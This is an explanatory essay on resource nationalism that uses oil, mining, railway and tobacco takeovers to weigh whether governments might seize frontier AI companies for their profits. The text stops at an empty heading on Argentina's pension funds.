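# Resource nationalism and the economic motive for seizing AI companies

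## What does it mean to seize a company for its rents?

Resource nationalism is the policy or demand that a country's people own its natural resources, or at least receive a larger share of the income from them. Governments have acted on it by raising taxes on oil and mining companies, rewriting contracts and, in the most drastic cases, taking the companies over. Much of its appeal comes from the amount of money involved. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (2012) that oil, gas and mining supplied over half of government revenue in many petroleum-rich countries.

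In 2026 American politicians began to talk about artificial intelligence in similar terms. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, develop the most capable models. Some people expect their profits to rival those of an oil boom. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of the largest ones, and President Donald Trump also spoke of a public stake. Earlier talk of a state takeover of AI had mostly concerned weapons and spies. Answering whether money alone could bring about a takeover requires a few terms from the economics of oil.

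### Rent

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including wages, equipment and the normal return investors could earn elsewhere, and sells for $70. The remaining $60 is rent, meaning profit above what it takes to keep the owners, workers and capital in the business. If the state took $30 of it, or even $59, the company would still do better by pumping than by stopping. This makes rent unusually attractive to tax, because a state can take most of it and still get the oil, while taxing wages too heavily reduces how much people work.

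In practice the $60 is hard to measure, because the $10 has to include the cost of finding the field, dry wells and all. Say that finding it accounts for $6 and pumping for $4. Once the wells are in place, the company will keep pumping as long as it gets at least $4 a barrel, so the state could take $66 and the oil would still flow. But the extra $6 is not rent in the full sense, because it repays money the company has already spent. Economists call it a quasi-rent, and a company that loses it on one field has little reason to look for the next. Much of the quarrel between oil companies and governments is about how much of the money is rent and how much is quasi-rent. Land (2008), in *Resource Rent Taxation*, describes frequent brinkmanship between industry and host countries (the countries where a company has its assets) over how to divide the gains from a boom, and warns that the uncertainty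 may hold back later investment.

### From a higher tax to full ownership

A state that wants more of the $60 has a range of tools. *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries (FARI)*, an IMF presentation (Luca, 2016), lists royalties, income taxes, additional profits taxes, shares of "profit oil" and state participation (part-ownership) together as fiscal instruments. For an oil ministry, then, owning shares is one more way to collect revenue. The table lists tools from mildest to strongest and applies each one separately, at an invented rate, to the barrel that costs $10.

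| What the state takes | When oil sells for $70 (rent $60) | When oil sells for $12 (rent $2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 40% on profit above the normal return | $24.00 | $0.80 |
| Royalty of 20% of the price | $14.00 | $2.40 |
| Half of what is left after costs (profit share) | $30.00 | $1.00 |
| Minority stake of 30% | $18.00 | $0.60 |
| Majority stake of 60% | $36.00 | $1.20 |
| Full ownership | $60.00 | $2.00 |

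A royalty is charged on the price of oil, regardless of what the oil costs to produce. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $12, the rent is $2, but a 20% royalty would take $2.40, so the company would lose 40 cents on every barrel. A government can also take a stake in the company. A minority stake gives it dividends and some votes, and a majority stake gives it control. Full ownership also gives it all the profits, and all the losses when oil sells for less than $10.

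The tools are ordered by how much control they give the state, which does not always match how much money they raise. Half of the profit, for example, is worth more to the treasury than a 30% stake. States also combine the tools. With a 10% royalty, a 40% tax on the remaining rent and a 20% stake in what is left after the tax, the state collects $7, $21.20 and $6.36, for a total of $34.56 of the $60, or about 58%. Economists call this share the government take. Arithmetically, a tax could push it close to 100% while leaving the shares, managers and contracts unchanged.

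Seizure is a narrower idea. It means a state taking ownership or control of a company against its owners' will, with or without compensation. Profit taxes, royalties and profit shares do not count, however heavy they are. A stake counts if the state forces it on the owners, and a forced minority stake is a partial seizure. A stake that the state buys from willing sellers, or receives in return for a subsidy, does not count. Sanders's proposal has the legal form of a tax, but the companies would have to pay it in shares, which makes it a seizure of half the company. A sale that owners accept under threat is harder to classify, and it helps to ask what would have happened if they had refused.

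Nationalization is the transfer of a company or industry to state ownership, by force or by agreed purchase. An agreed purchase is not a seizure, but a government can seize a company without nationalizing it by installing its own managers and leaving the shares in private hands. The law firm Aceris Law notes that lawyers often use "nationalization" only for the taking of an entire sector.

Expropriation has a legal sense and an economic one. UNCTAD's *Pink Series Sequel*, a guide from the United Nations' trade and development body, defines direct expropriation as the transfer of title or the physical seizure of property. It defines indirect expropriation as a measure that permanently destroys an investment's value, or that leaves the owner unable to manage, use or control it in any meaningful way. Economists use the term more broadly, for any act by which a state takes more from an investment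 than the original terms allowed. By this definition, the 40% tax in the table is an expropriation if the company drilled its wells under a promise of 25%.

International law lets states take property for "economic, political, social or other reasons", as UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2013) puts it, but is stricter about how they do it. For foreign investments, the OECD lists a public purpose, a basis in law, equal treatment and compensation as conditions. Compensation is the difficult condition for a government in search of rents. Seizing a company for its rents usually means paying less than it is worth, because the market price already includes the rents that buyers expect. A state that pays the full price for an oilfield, for example, comes out ahead only if the field proves more valuable than buyers expected or if the state runs it better.

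### Four motives and a test

A state may want a company to raise revenue for the treasury, or to distribute the income to its citizens through dividends, cheap services or a fund in their name. It may also want to control prices or jobs, or to protect its military security by using what the company makes or keeping others from using it. Only the revenue and distribution motives depend on rents. A government can take over a loss-making railway to save the jobs on it, and governments at war have had reasons to run factories that earned nothing.

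Ministers tend to offer several of these reasons at once, so their speeches are poorer evidence of motive than what the government did with the company and its profits after the takeover. Profits that flowed into the general budget suggest a revenue motive, and payments to households suggest distribution. If the state ran the company at a loss to hold down prices, or reserved its output for the army, it probably never wanted the company for its rents. This evidence is imperfect because governments can spend general revenue on any purpose, including using oil income to buy tanks.

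The timing of a takeover helps show its motive. *The Cyclical Phenomenon of Resource Nationalism in Latin America* (2020) traces the region's episodes to high resource prices and to the end of successful rounds of investment, when production and reserves are rising. Governments then raised taxes and broke contracts with private investors. *Resource Nationalism and Regulatory Reform* describes the same moment in terms of government revenue, when the price of a country's mineral rises but the "tax take" does not. A takeover looks motivated by rents if it follows a jump in profits, and by security if it follows an invasion or a blockade. But wars also push up the price of oil, so some cases will fit both readings.

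The remaining check is whether the government could have collected the same sum by taxing the company. If it could have and took the company over anyway, it either wanted something besides the money or doubted that a tax would raise that much in practice. Working out which requires knowledge of the country's tax office and courts.

Security and economic motives should be easier to tell apart when a government seizes an AI company than when it seizes an oilfield, because they would affect the company's sales in opposite ways. A government that took over a frontier AI company for security would give up revenue by limiting who could use the best models, while one that wanted the rents would keep selling to almost anyone who paid.

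### The motives behind the forecasts

By this test, most forecasts of a state takeover of AI are about security. The best known dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its fourth part, *IV. The Project*, predicts that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The reasons it gives are Chinese espionage, the military power of superintelligent systems, the danger of losing control of them, and the need for a chain of command that does not end with a company's chief executive. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and some companies to reach a value of $10 trillion, but in his argument these sums draw the government's attention to AI and are not its motive for taking over.

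Aschenbrenner wrote that the project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected the companies to go back to developing civilian uses privately once the dangerous period had passed. A government that wanted rents would keep the civilian uses for itself, since they have most of the customers.

Later forecasts of this kind are more cautious about ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, argues that the United States has already begun a "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private while the state adds controls in stages. The first controls are reporting and testing, followed by conditions on the release of some models, and then classified work and priority government access to the companies' capacity. An outright takeover becomes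 a serious option only if those measures disappoint or a crisis occurs. The article names four developments that could push Washington further: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock. None of these concerns revenue, and money comes up mainly as an obstacle, because a direct takeover would raise the question of compensation.

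Alex Karp's prediction of nationalization is harder to classify. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and armed forces. In March 2026, at a conference of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he made the most quoted remark on the subject, saying that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and also turns its back on the military, the result will be nationalization. Quoted alone, the remark is half about security, but much of the full conversation, on The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), is about wealth. Karp expected politicians to discover nationalization as a winning issue once "there's going to be 50 unlikable people with all the money". He also compared it to a wealth tax, which he thinks wins support because it hurts the rich, even though it does nothing for the poor. That motive is distributive in a sense,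 but a government could satisfy it without raising any revenue.

By June, Karp had largely dropped the military from his warnings. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", and as blaming executives who attribute their layoffs to AI. A few days later Karp told CNBC that within two years the left would find Sanders's 50% too little, which The Next Web interpreted as a forecast of full nationalization in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). This is the closest a prominent executive has come to an economic forecast, but it deserves some skepticism because Karp had good reason to frighten AI companies into cooperating with the Pentagon. Palantir's own products rely on frontier models, including Anthropic's, and the company stands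 to lose if the makers of those models fall out with the Pentagon, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has touched on both motives. In early March 2026, while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, Altman took questions on X. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he denied any government threat against OpenAI and called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". That discussion concerned the state's authority over a military supplier. In April, Altman addressed money when he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Lichtenberg, he had also been pitching a government stake to officials in private. These are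 offers rather than seizures, although an owner who fears seizure has a motive to make them.

People who want a takeover give a wider range of reasons than people who merely predict one. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) makes the distributional argument that executives who expect their products to destroy livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues for taking it out of the hands of oligarchs, for the sake of jobs and freedom as well as safety. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies if investors abandon them. This cannot be a case for seizing rents, because a company that the markets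 have rejected has none to seize. Trump spoke most plainly about money. He said in June that if the companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says Bernie Sanders Will Regret Only Wanting 50% Public Ownership*).

The economic forecast exists mostly in fragments, in Karp's warnings and in the arguments of people who want it to come true. Stated as a testable claim, the forecast is that if a few AI companies come to collect a large part of national income as rent, governments will want that money for their budgets and voters, and taxes and negotiated stakes will not satisfy them for long. Governments would then take ownership or control against the owners' will, even where there is no military threat.

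## What did governments gain and lose by seizing oil companies and mines?

Oil offers the most evidence on whether a takeover pays, because so many governments have tried one. Over a quarter of the major producing countries nationalized their petroleum industries between 1968 and 1978, according to *Power Grabs and Crude Decisions*, an essay by the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi for Harvard's Joint Center for History and Economics. State companies now control about 90% of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to Bauerle Danzman in *Book Review Roundtable*. It is harder to tell whether the takeovers made governments richer, because the price of Saudi crude nearly quadrupled in the last three months of 1973, and a government would have gained from that under almost any contract. The most useful cases have good records of what governments and companies each received before and after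 the takeover.

### Iran

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, pumped Iran's oil under a concession, a contract that gave it exclusive rights to the oil in an area for a fixed period in return for payments to the government. The British government had bought 51% of the company in 1914 to secure fuel for the navy. Under the first concession, Iran received 16% of net profits, and the company's accountants decided what counted as profit. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran* records that the company's profits fell by about 36% between 1930 and 1931, while Iran's payments fell by 76%. Reza Shah cancelled the concession in 1932. In 1933 he accepted a new one that paid four shillings per ton of oil plus 20% of dividends above a threshold. The fixed rate per ton protected Iran when oil prices fell but did not increase when they rose, and Britain later limited the dividends.

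From 1945 to 1947 Britain collected about £48 million in tax from Anglo-Iranian, and Iran received about £20 million. Iranian negotiators asked for half the profits, as Venezuela already had. The company answered that Venezuela was sharing only profits made in Venezuela, while Anglo-Iranian earned money in many countries. Its chairman, William Fraser, suggested putting the Iranian business into a separate subsidiary and splitting that subsidiary's profits, but the agreement signed in July 1949 only raised the royalty to six shillings and adjusted the other payments. It would still have raised Iran's receipts for 1949 from £13.5 million to £22.9 million. Opponents in parliament prolonged debate on the bill to approve the agreement until time ran out, and the government withdrew the bill in December 1950, the month the American companies in Saudi Arabia conceded an equal split. In March 1951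 the Iranian parliament voted to nationalize.

Advisers to Mohammad Mosaddeq, who became prime minister that April, wrongly believed that the West could not do without Iranian oil. Britain organized an embargo, the company sued buyers, and producers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq pumped more. Iran's output fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. Over the same two years, world output rose by 2.1 million barrels a day, more than three times what Iran had been producing.

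Mosaddeq turned down two offers that would have brought Iran oil revenue. In August 1951 a British delegation offered an equal division of profits. In February 1953 Britain and the United States offered to leave Iranians in control of the industry. An international court would set the compensation, and Iran would pay no more than a quarter of its export proceeds towards it in cash. A government that wanted only revenue would probably have taken the second offer, if not the first. But Mosaddeq also wanted to end British influence in Iran, and he had risen to power on the promise of nationalization, so his supporters might have treated any compromise as treason. Britain and the United States encouraged the coup that removed him in August 1953.

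Under the 1954 settlement, Iran kept ownership of the oil installations. A consortium of foreign companies ran them and kept half the profits, and Anglo-Iranian held 40% of the consortium. Iran agreed to pay the company £25 million over ten years. The other members paid it more, £32.4 million in the first year and then ten cents a barrel until they had paid $510 million. Iran's oil revenue was $90 million in 1955, twice the $44.8 million of 1950, on half the output. Iran did better than it had under the old concession, but badly compared with Saudi Arabia, which had won the same equal split without losing three years of exports.

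### Saudi Arabia

In December 1950 the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), owned by four American oil companies, agreed to give the Saudi government half its profits. Time reported that the news delighted other oil states and dismayed Britain. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Funkhouser, 1951) records an Aramco executive telling the State Department in confidence that Saudi Arabia would receive $110 million of the company's $220 million net profit for 1950. The money would come through royalties, duties and two new income taxes, and those taxes would virtually eliminate what Aramco owed in American tax. The US Treasury was in effect paying for part of the Saudi share, so the deal cost Aramco less than it appeared to. In Iran, by contrast, the British government taxed the oil company and was also its majority shareholder, so it stood to lose both tax revenue and dividends from a generous settlement.

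Mahdavi (2014) compares Iran and Saudi Arabia to argue that an unfair split of oil profits encourages nationalization. Britain took the larger share of Iran's oil profits between 1930 and 1950, whereas the American and Saudi shares were nearly equal, and Iran nationalized more than twenty years before Saudi Arabia. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differed in many other ways. For example, Iran, unlike Saudi Arabia, had a parliament in which politicians competed to be the toughest on the oil company.

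The equal split did not last in Saudi Arabia either. In 1971 the Gulf producers obtained 55%, and the governments' share later reached about two-thirds. The Saudi oil minister, Zaki Yamani, also wanted a share of the ownership, which he called "participation" to distinguish it from the outright nationalizations in Algeria, Libya and Iraq. In June 1971 he persuaded most members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) to demand 20% of the companies' operations, rising to 51%. The states would pay "net book value", according to *The Seven Sisters*, Anthony Sampson's history of the oil companies. Net book value is what the wells and pipelines cost, less depreciation, so it excludes the oil in the ground and therefore most of the rent.

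Saudi Arabia bought 25% of Aramco in January 1973 for a little over $500 million, under a plan to reach 51% by 1982. War and the oil embargo made that schedule obsolete within a year. Kuwait announced that it would take 60% of its own oil company, and Saudi Arabia raised its stake in Aramco to 60% in 1974. The two sides signed the sale of the rest in 1980 and backdated it to 1976. The American owners agreed to every stage, so none of this was formally a seizure, but they knew that refusing would lead to nationalization. Yamani had warned them of "a worldwide trend toward nationalization", and Frank Jungers, then Aramco's chief executive, later said that the company had obeyed the Saudi embargo against its own country "in lieu of being nationalized".

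The Saudi government had little more profit to gain from owning Aramco, because it already taxed the company so heavily. Time's *Oil*, written when the government held 25% of the company, reports that each barrel brought the government $7 in royalties and taxes, cost about 12 cents to produce, and left Aramco a little over 50 cents in profit. The government was therefore collecting about 93% of the profit, not counting the profit on its own shares. At the time, Aramco produced 7.3 million barrels a day, which brought in nearly $19 billion a year in taxes and royalties and left the company about $1.3 billion in profit. Time's *Faisal and Oil Driving Toward a New World Order* put the price of the last 40% at $2 billion, less than a month of Saudi oil earnings. Later in the decade, Aramco was still paying the American companies $800 million to $900 million a year, or roughly 25 cents a barrel,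 according to estimates in Time's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties*.

Ownership did give the Saudi government more say over what Aramco built. *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024) describes a plan to capture the natural gas that Aramco had been burning off and use it to supply new Saudi industries, at an estimated cost of $12 billion to $14 billion. The American shareholders saw little profit in the plan, but the government paid for it and Aramco built it. Oil output rose from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to 8.2 million in 1974, and the workforce doubled between 1971 and 1976. The government kept the foreign engineers, promoted Saudis gradually and retained Aramco to run the business after buying it. Aramco published this history itself, which is a reason to doubt its claim that the transfer was the smoothest the world had seen, but the production figures support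 the broader point that it went smoothly.

### Chile

Chile's dispute was over compensation. In July 1971 its Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the large copper mines, most of which belonged jointly to the state and two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott. The constitutional amendment set compensation at book value, minus several deductions, and allowed the president to subtract "excess profits" going back to 1955. President Salvador Allende counted any return above 12% a year as excess and arrived at $774 million, of which $410 million was for Kennecott's mine, El Teniente. After further deductions, the comptroller general calculated a balance of about minus $310 million for El Teniente, so Kennecott would receive nothing. The balances for Anaconda's two main mines were also negative.

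Allende's formula worked like a resource rent tax, which is a tax on profit above a normal return, except that it applied retroactively to sixteen years of profits and took everything above that return. The companies had already paid Chile's taxes for those years. Some of their profit was surely rent, since the ore was rich and cheap to mine. But a rule that retroactively caps profits from good years without making up for bad ones also takes quasi-rent, the money that repays earlier risks.

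Chile's takeover of its copper mines brought no windfall. Copper prices had already dropped in 1971, Kennecott went to European courts to claim shipments of Chilean copper, and many experienced staff left. National output nevertheless rose slightly between 1970 and 1973. The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 agreed to pay Anaconda about $250 million and Kennecott about $68 million, but it kept the mines. They became the state company Codelco, and for decades a law required Codelco to give 10% of its export sales to the armed forces. Foreign companies returned to develop new deposits under contracts that promised stable taxes, and private mines now produce most of Chile's copper.

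### Venezuela

Venezuela took over its oil industry twice, with very different results. By the early 1970s, its taxes took most of the profit and the foreign companies' concessions were due to start expiring in 1983, so the companies had little reason to invest. Output fell from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 2.3 million in 1976. The government nationalized the industry in January 1976 and paid the companies around $1 billion, based on book value. The new state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), kept the old companies' Venezuelan managers and bought technical help from the former owners. Output passed three million barrels a day in the 1990s, partly because PDVSA had invited foreign companies back to develop the heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt.

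President Hugo Chávez reversed that opening. After a strike in 2002 and 2003, the government dismissed some 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the staff. In 2007, with oil prices high and the Orinoco plants built, a decree required the foreign companies there to hand over stakes to PDVSA. *International Property Rights Versus the Sovereign Rights of States* (Ndi, 2011) notes that Chevron, Statoil, Total and BP were among those that complied. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, lost their projects and went to arbitration, where ConocoPhillips won an award of more than $8 billion in 2019.

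This second takeover looks much more like seizing rents. The money reached the government, which used PDVSA to pay for social programmes directly, but too little of it went back into the fields. The Center for the Study of Democracy lists PDVSA among the Latin American state companies that politicians turned into tools of patronage and political finance. Output dropped below 600,000 barrels a day in 2020 and recovered to around a million by 2025. American sanctions explain only part of the collapse, since output had already fallen by about half when Washington blocked PDVSA's oil sales to the United States in January 2019. In January 2026 American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and later that month the National Assembly changed the oil law to let private companies operate fields and sell the oil themselves.

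### Norway

Norway collects most of its oil rent while private companies continue to invest. In 1972 it founded a state oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), and gave it a large share of new licences, usually half. Companies knew this before they bid, so it was not a seizure. The special petroleum tax of 1975 was harsher on companies because it also applied to fields they had developed under earlier terms. Economists who define "expropriation" broadly would include this tax.

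Today an oil company in Norway pays ordinary corporate tax of 22% on its profit and a special tax of 71.8% on what remains, for a combined rate of 78% (22 + 0.718 × 78). Companies still invest because the state also bears most of the costs. As a simplified example, suppose a company spends $100 on a field that later returns $130. Deductions and refunds give back $78 of the spending, and the tax takes 78% of the $130. The company has put in $22 of its own money and receives $28.60, a return of 30%, the same as it would have earned with no tax. A 78% royalty would have made the project unprofitable, because a royalty is charged on revenue without deducting costs, and the company would have received $28.60 after spending the full $100.

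The state also owns direct stakes in many fields, paying its share of the costs and taking its share of the income. Where it owns 30% of a field and taxes the other owners at 78%, it gets about 85% of the profit. It also receives dividends from Equinor, which is two-thirds state-owned. To keep companies from hiding profit by selling oil cheaply to their own affiliates, an official board sets the price used to calculate their tax. The surplus goes into a sovereign wealth fund that was worth about $2 trillion by the end of 2025.

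### Revenue and efficiency under state companies

The experience of Norway and Saudi Arabia suggests that a state can capture most of the rent through taxes, but Mahdavi's statistics favor state ownership, specifically when the state also controls production. His dataset covers 187 countries over 116 years and separates states that merely own an oil company from those whose company runs the fields. *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* (Mahdavi, 2020) finds that nationalization raised the state's share of oil revenue and made both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. However, a larger share does not always bring in more money, and in Iran in 1952 it did not.

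His closest test is Iran's second takeover. In 1973 the Shah ended the consortium's control and made its members privileged buyers of Iranian oil. Based on totals in Encyclopaedia Iranica, Iran's oil income averaged about $1.05 a barrel from 1955 to 1973 and about $10.10 from 1974 to 1978, but most of that increase came from higher oil prices. In *The Dynamics of Nationalization in Pahlavi Iran*, Mahdavi (2020) tries to isolate the effect of control by comparing Iran's revenue with BP's projections. He finds a gain in 1974 and 1975, followed by trouble in 1976, when the oil companies retaliated by restricting Iran's access to buyers. The accuracy of his estimate of the gain depends on how well the projections account for the price jump of late 1973. The companies' restrictions were incomplete, since by the end of 1977 the national company was selling 1.7 million barrels a day directly.

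The Shah's fall in 1979 seems to conflict with the finding about survival. Mahdavi answers that the Shah controlled production but not sales, so he could not keep the revenue steady. In Bauerle Danzman's roundtable on the book, the political scientist John Duffield replies that control of production may then be too narrow a definition of nationalization. Duffield also doubts that the Shah felt insecure enough to fit the theory. Bauerle Danzman raises a problem of cause and effect, since companies may refuse better terms to a weak leader they expect to outlast, leaving that leader no option but seizure.

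Most evidence suggests that private owners are more efficient. In 2008, Christian Wolf and Michael Pollitt, economists at Cambridge, studied 60 share offerings by 28 national oil companies. Over the seven years around the first sale, output rose by 40% and capital spending by 47%, while the number of workers for a given amount of business fell by 35%. Governments choose when to sell and may pick companies that are already improving, so the sale may explain only part of these changes. Comparisons of output can also understate the efficiency of OPEC's state companies, which sometimes hold back oil to support the price.

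A government that replaces a taxpaying company with a state-owned one does not automatically gain revenue, even if the new company is well run, because it still has to collect the money. The Natural Resource Governance Institute counts at least 25 countries where the national oil company collects revenues equal to more than a fifth of the government's own, and observes that the benefit to the government depends on how much the company has to hand over.

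### Mali and Niger

Two recent mining disputes in West Africa began similarly but had different motives. Mali's military government adopted a mining code in 2023 that raised royalties and the stake the state could take in mines. It also demanded back taxes after an audit. The Canadian company Barrick, which owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold complex, resisted. Mali detained four of its employees, blocked its exports and, in January 2025, removed about three tonnes of gold by helicopter. Barrick stopped work, and in June a court in Bamako put the mine under a provisional administrator.

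Mali and Barrick settled in November 2025. Mali dropped the charges, released the employees and returned control of the mine, and Barrick withdrew its arbitration claim. Reuters reported that Barrick would pay 244 billion CFA francs, about $430 million. Mali very probably seized the mine mainly to collect revenue, since it gave the mine back once it had a deal. But the seizure also cost Mali its share of most of a year's production while gold prices were setting records. The complex had produced about 720,000 ounces in 2024, worth more than $2 billion at 2025 prices.

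Niger's quarrel with Orano, a French state-controlled uranium company, had more to do with France than with money. The officers who seized power in 2023 expelled French troops, and in June 2025 they nationalized Somaïr, a uranium mine in which Orano held 63.4% and Niger the rest. Their economic complaint was that Orano had taken about 86% of the uranium since 1971, far more than its shareholding. But the mine was earning little by then, because the closed border with Benin had cut off its export route. In September 2025 an arbitration tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium stockpiled there. Niger trucked out about 1,000 tonnes that November anyway, and early in 2026 it was still at the airport in Niamey.

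## Were railways, utilities and other businesses taken over for revenue?

AI companies sell a service and own no mineral deposit, so railways and power companies may be a closer precedent than oilfields. A service can also earn a rent, or profit above a normal return, if its customers have no good alternative. Suppose a power company can supply a unit of electricity for 4 cents, including a normal return, and customers would pay 10. A state that takes over the company can charge 10 cents and keep 6 as revenue, or charge 4 and leave the 6 with customers. The old owners lose the rent either way, but the state gains revenue only if it charges the higher price. The lower price shares the rent among customers in proportion to the power they use, so an aluminium smelter gains far more than a household.

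### The Prussian railways

In November 1879 the Prussian cabinet asked parliament for the power and money to buy several large private railways. Its case, published in English by the Railroad Gazette as *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership* (1880), was mostly about how badly the private lines worked together. It said that rival companies built wasteful competing lines, gave secret rebates to big shippers and offered cheap rates on imports that undercut Prussia's protective tariffs. The cabinet argued that inspectors could not stop this without ruining the companies, and that a single state administration would cost less to run, could charge simple and cheap rates, and would serve the army better.

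Revenue played a modest part in this argument. The cabinet accepted that the railways had to earn interest on their capital, and thought any further profit should not exceed what the state needed for its current expenses. This limit was loose, since a state's expenses can always grow.

Railway receipts had been falling, so the timing does not suggest that the government was after high profits either. Dividends had been erratic for a decade, and the cabinet expected most shareholders to welcome a fixed income from the government, even one slightly below what they had been getting. The cabinet also said that the state's own railways had so far held back from competing fully with the private lines, and could not hold back much longer. The owners agreed to sell, but they had reason to worry about what would happen if they refused.

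Prussia bought about 8,400 miles of railway line between 1879 and 1885, according to economist Dan Bogart's *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (2008). He reports that, by most estimates, the state railways came to supply nearly 20% of government revenue and earned a return 2 to 3 percentage points above the interest rate on government bonds.

The share of Prussia's revenue that came from state enterprises depends heavily on whether one subtracts working expenses and debt payments. Hansard (1912), the record of the British Parliament, gives German estimates for 1910 that combine the railways with state forests and mines. These enterprises took in £127.2 million, or 74% of Prussia's gross revenue. After working expenses, they brought in £28 million, or 37% of net revenue. But Prussia also paid £19.2 million a year on its debt, most of which it had apparently run up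 for the same enterprises. Subtracting all of these payments leaves £8.8 million, about 12% of net revenue. That was still equal to 56% of what Prussia collected in income tax.

Prussia could make this money without underpaying the owners, because it could borrow more cheaply than they could. Suppose a railway earns 5 million marks a year. Investors who worry about bad years want a 5% return, so they value it at 100 million. If a state borrows 100 million at 4% to pay the full price, it owes 4 million a year in interest and keeps 1 million. Taxpayers now carry the risk of bad years, but the gain gives a government a fiscal reason to buy a company even at the market price.

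The chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, probably cared more about the money than the cabinet's argument suggests, because railway profits spared him from asking parliament for new taxes. Prussia also acted in some ways like an owner protecting its profits. Bogart quotes a German critic, Arthur Böhtlingk, who complained that the railway minister kept saying the lines were full but didn't build enough new ones.

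### Railways in other countries

Japanese ministers repeatedly cited Prussia's profits before Japan bought out 17 private companies under a 1906 law, although the army had wanted state railways all along. To find out which motives mattered in general, Bogart collected data on the mileage owned by companies and by the state in 35 countries and colonies from 1860 to 1912. He counted any year-to-year fall in a country's private mileage as nationalization. This method wrongly includes lines that closed and misses some purchases in years when companies were also building. By his count, states nationalized more than 50,000 miles, about a tenth of the railway mileage built by 1910.

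If governments nationalized railways for revenue, we would expect them to have waited until companies had built a dense network and customers were rich enough to pay for it. Bogart finds some support for this, since higher income per head was associated with more nationalization where networks were dense and less where they were sparse. He thinks motives were mixed, with some states taking profitable lines for their income and others rescuing unprofitable ones. The pattern is weak evidence of a revenue motive, however, because a rich country with a dense network also has the most to gain from common timetables and through trains.

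The evidence for a military motive is stronger. Governments nationalized more when their neighbors were militarily powerful, and Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary all feared a war on two fronts. The United States, which had no such neighbors, took control of its railroads only in 1917, after it had entered a war. Governments also nationalized less when the head of government's power was more limited. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of these limits lowered the probability of nationalization by 27%, but the size of this effect is very uncertain because the estimate comes from only 29 countries.

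The motives in individual cases were mixed. Mexico took a controlling stake in a railway that could no longer afford to repair its track, and the Brazilian state of São Paulo bought a bankrupt one. But the first company the Italian state took over, in 1875, was by most accounts the most profitable. Bogart cites the historian Albert Schram, who argues that the government had raised the company's taxes over the previous three years to push it into financial trouble.

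Switzerland is the most interesting case for a modern democracy. Its voters rejected the purchase of one railway in 1891 but approved the purchase of the five largest in 1898, after a campaign whose slogan was "the Swiss railways for the Swiss people". Before the 1898 vote, the government had abolished the independent arbitrators who were to set the price. It then offered an average of 406 francs a share, about 9% below the market price of 445 just before the law. That discount was hardly large enough to have been the purpose of the takeover.

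Bogart also estimates that an increase of 13 percentage points in the share of a network that the state had nationalized slowed the network's later growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year. This result depends on a statistical method meant to separate the effect of nationalization from its causes, and a simpler calculation shows almost no effect. In a later study, *A global perspective on railway inefficiency and the rise of state ownership* (2010), he found that railways became less efficient as states nationalized more lines, but more efficient as states built more of their own. Taking over existing companies therefore seems to have done more harm than state ownership itself.

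### Tobacco

Revenue was much more clearly the motive for state tobacco monopolies. France had a royal monopoly from 1674, abolished it during the Revolution and restored it in 1810, when Napoleon needed money for his wars. The state bought the leaf, processed it in its own factories and set a price far above cost. Italy had so little interest in running the business itself that in 1868 it leased its monopoly to private investors for fifteen years, in return for a large advance and a share of the profits.

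Japan's tobacco tax was easy to evade, so the government moved to a monopoly in steps. It took control of the leaf trade in 1898, but smuggling continued. In 1904, at war with Russia and short of money, it also took over manufacturing and compensated the private makers, including Murai Brothers, in which the American Tobacco Company held a controlling stake.

Bismarck wanted a tobacco monopoly for the German Empire too, partly to pay for workers' insurance. The imperial parliament, the Reichstag, rejected it in 1882 by 276 votes to 43. Many members did not want to give him an income they could not control. He had bought the Prussian railways with much less trouble, perhaps because a promise of better service had won over businesses that shipped goods, while a tobacco monopoly offered smokers only higher prices.

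### Argentina's pension funds

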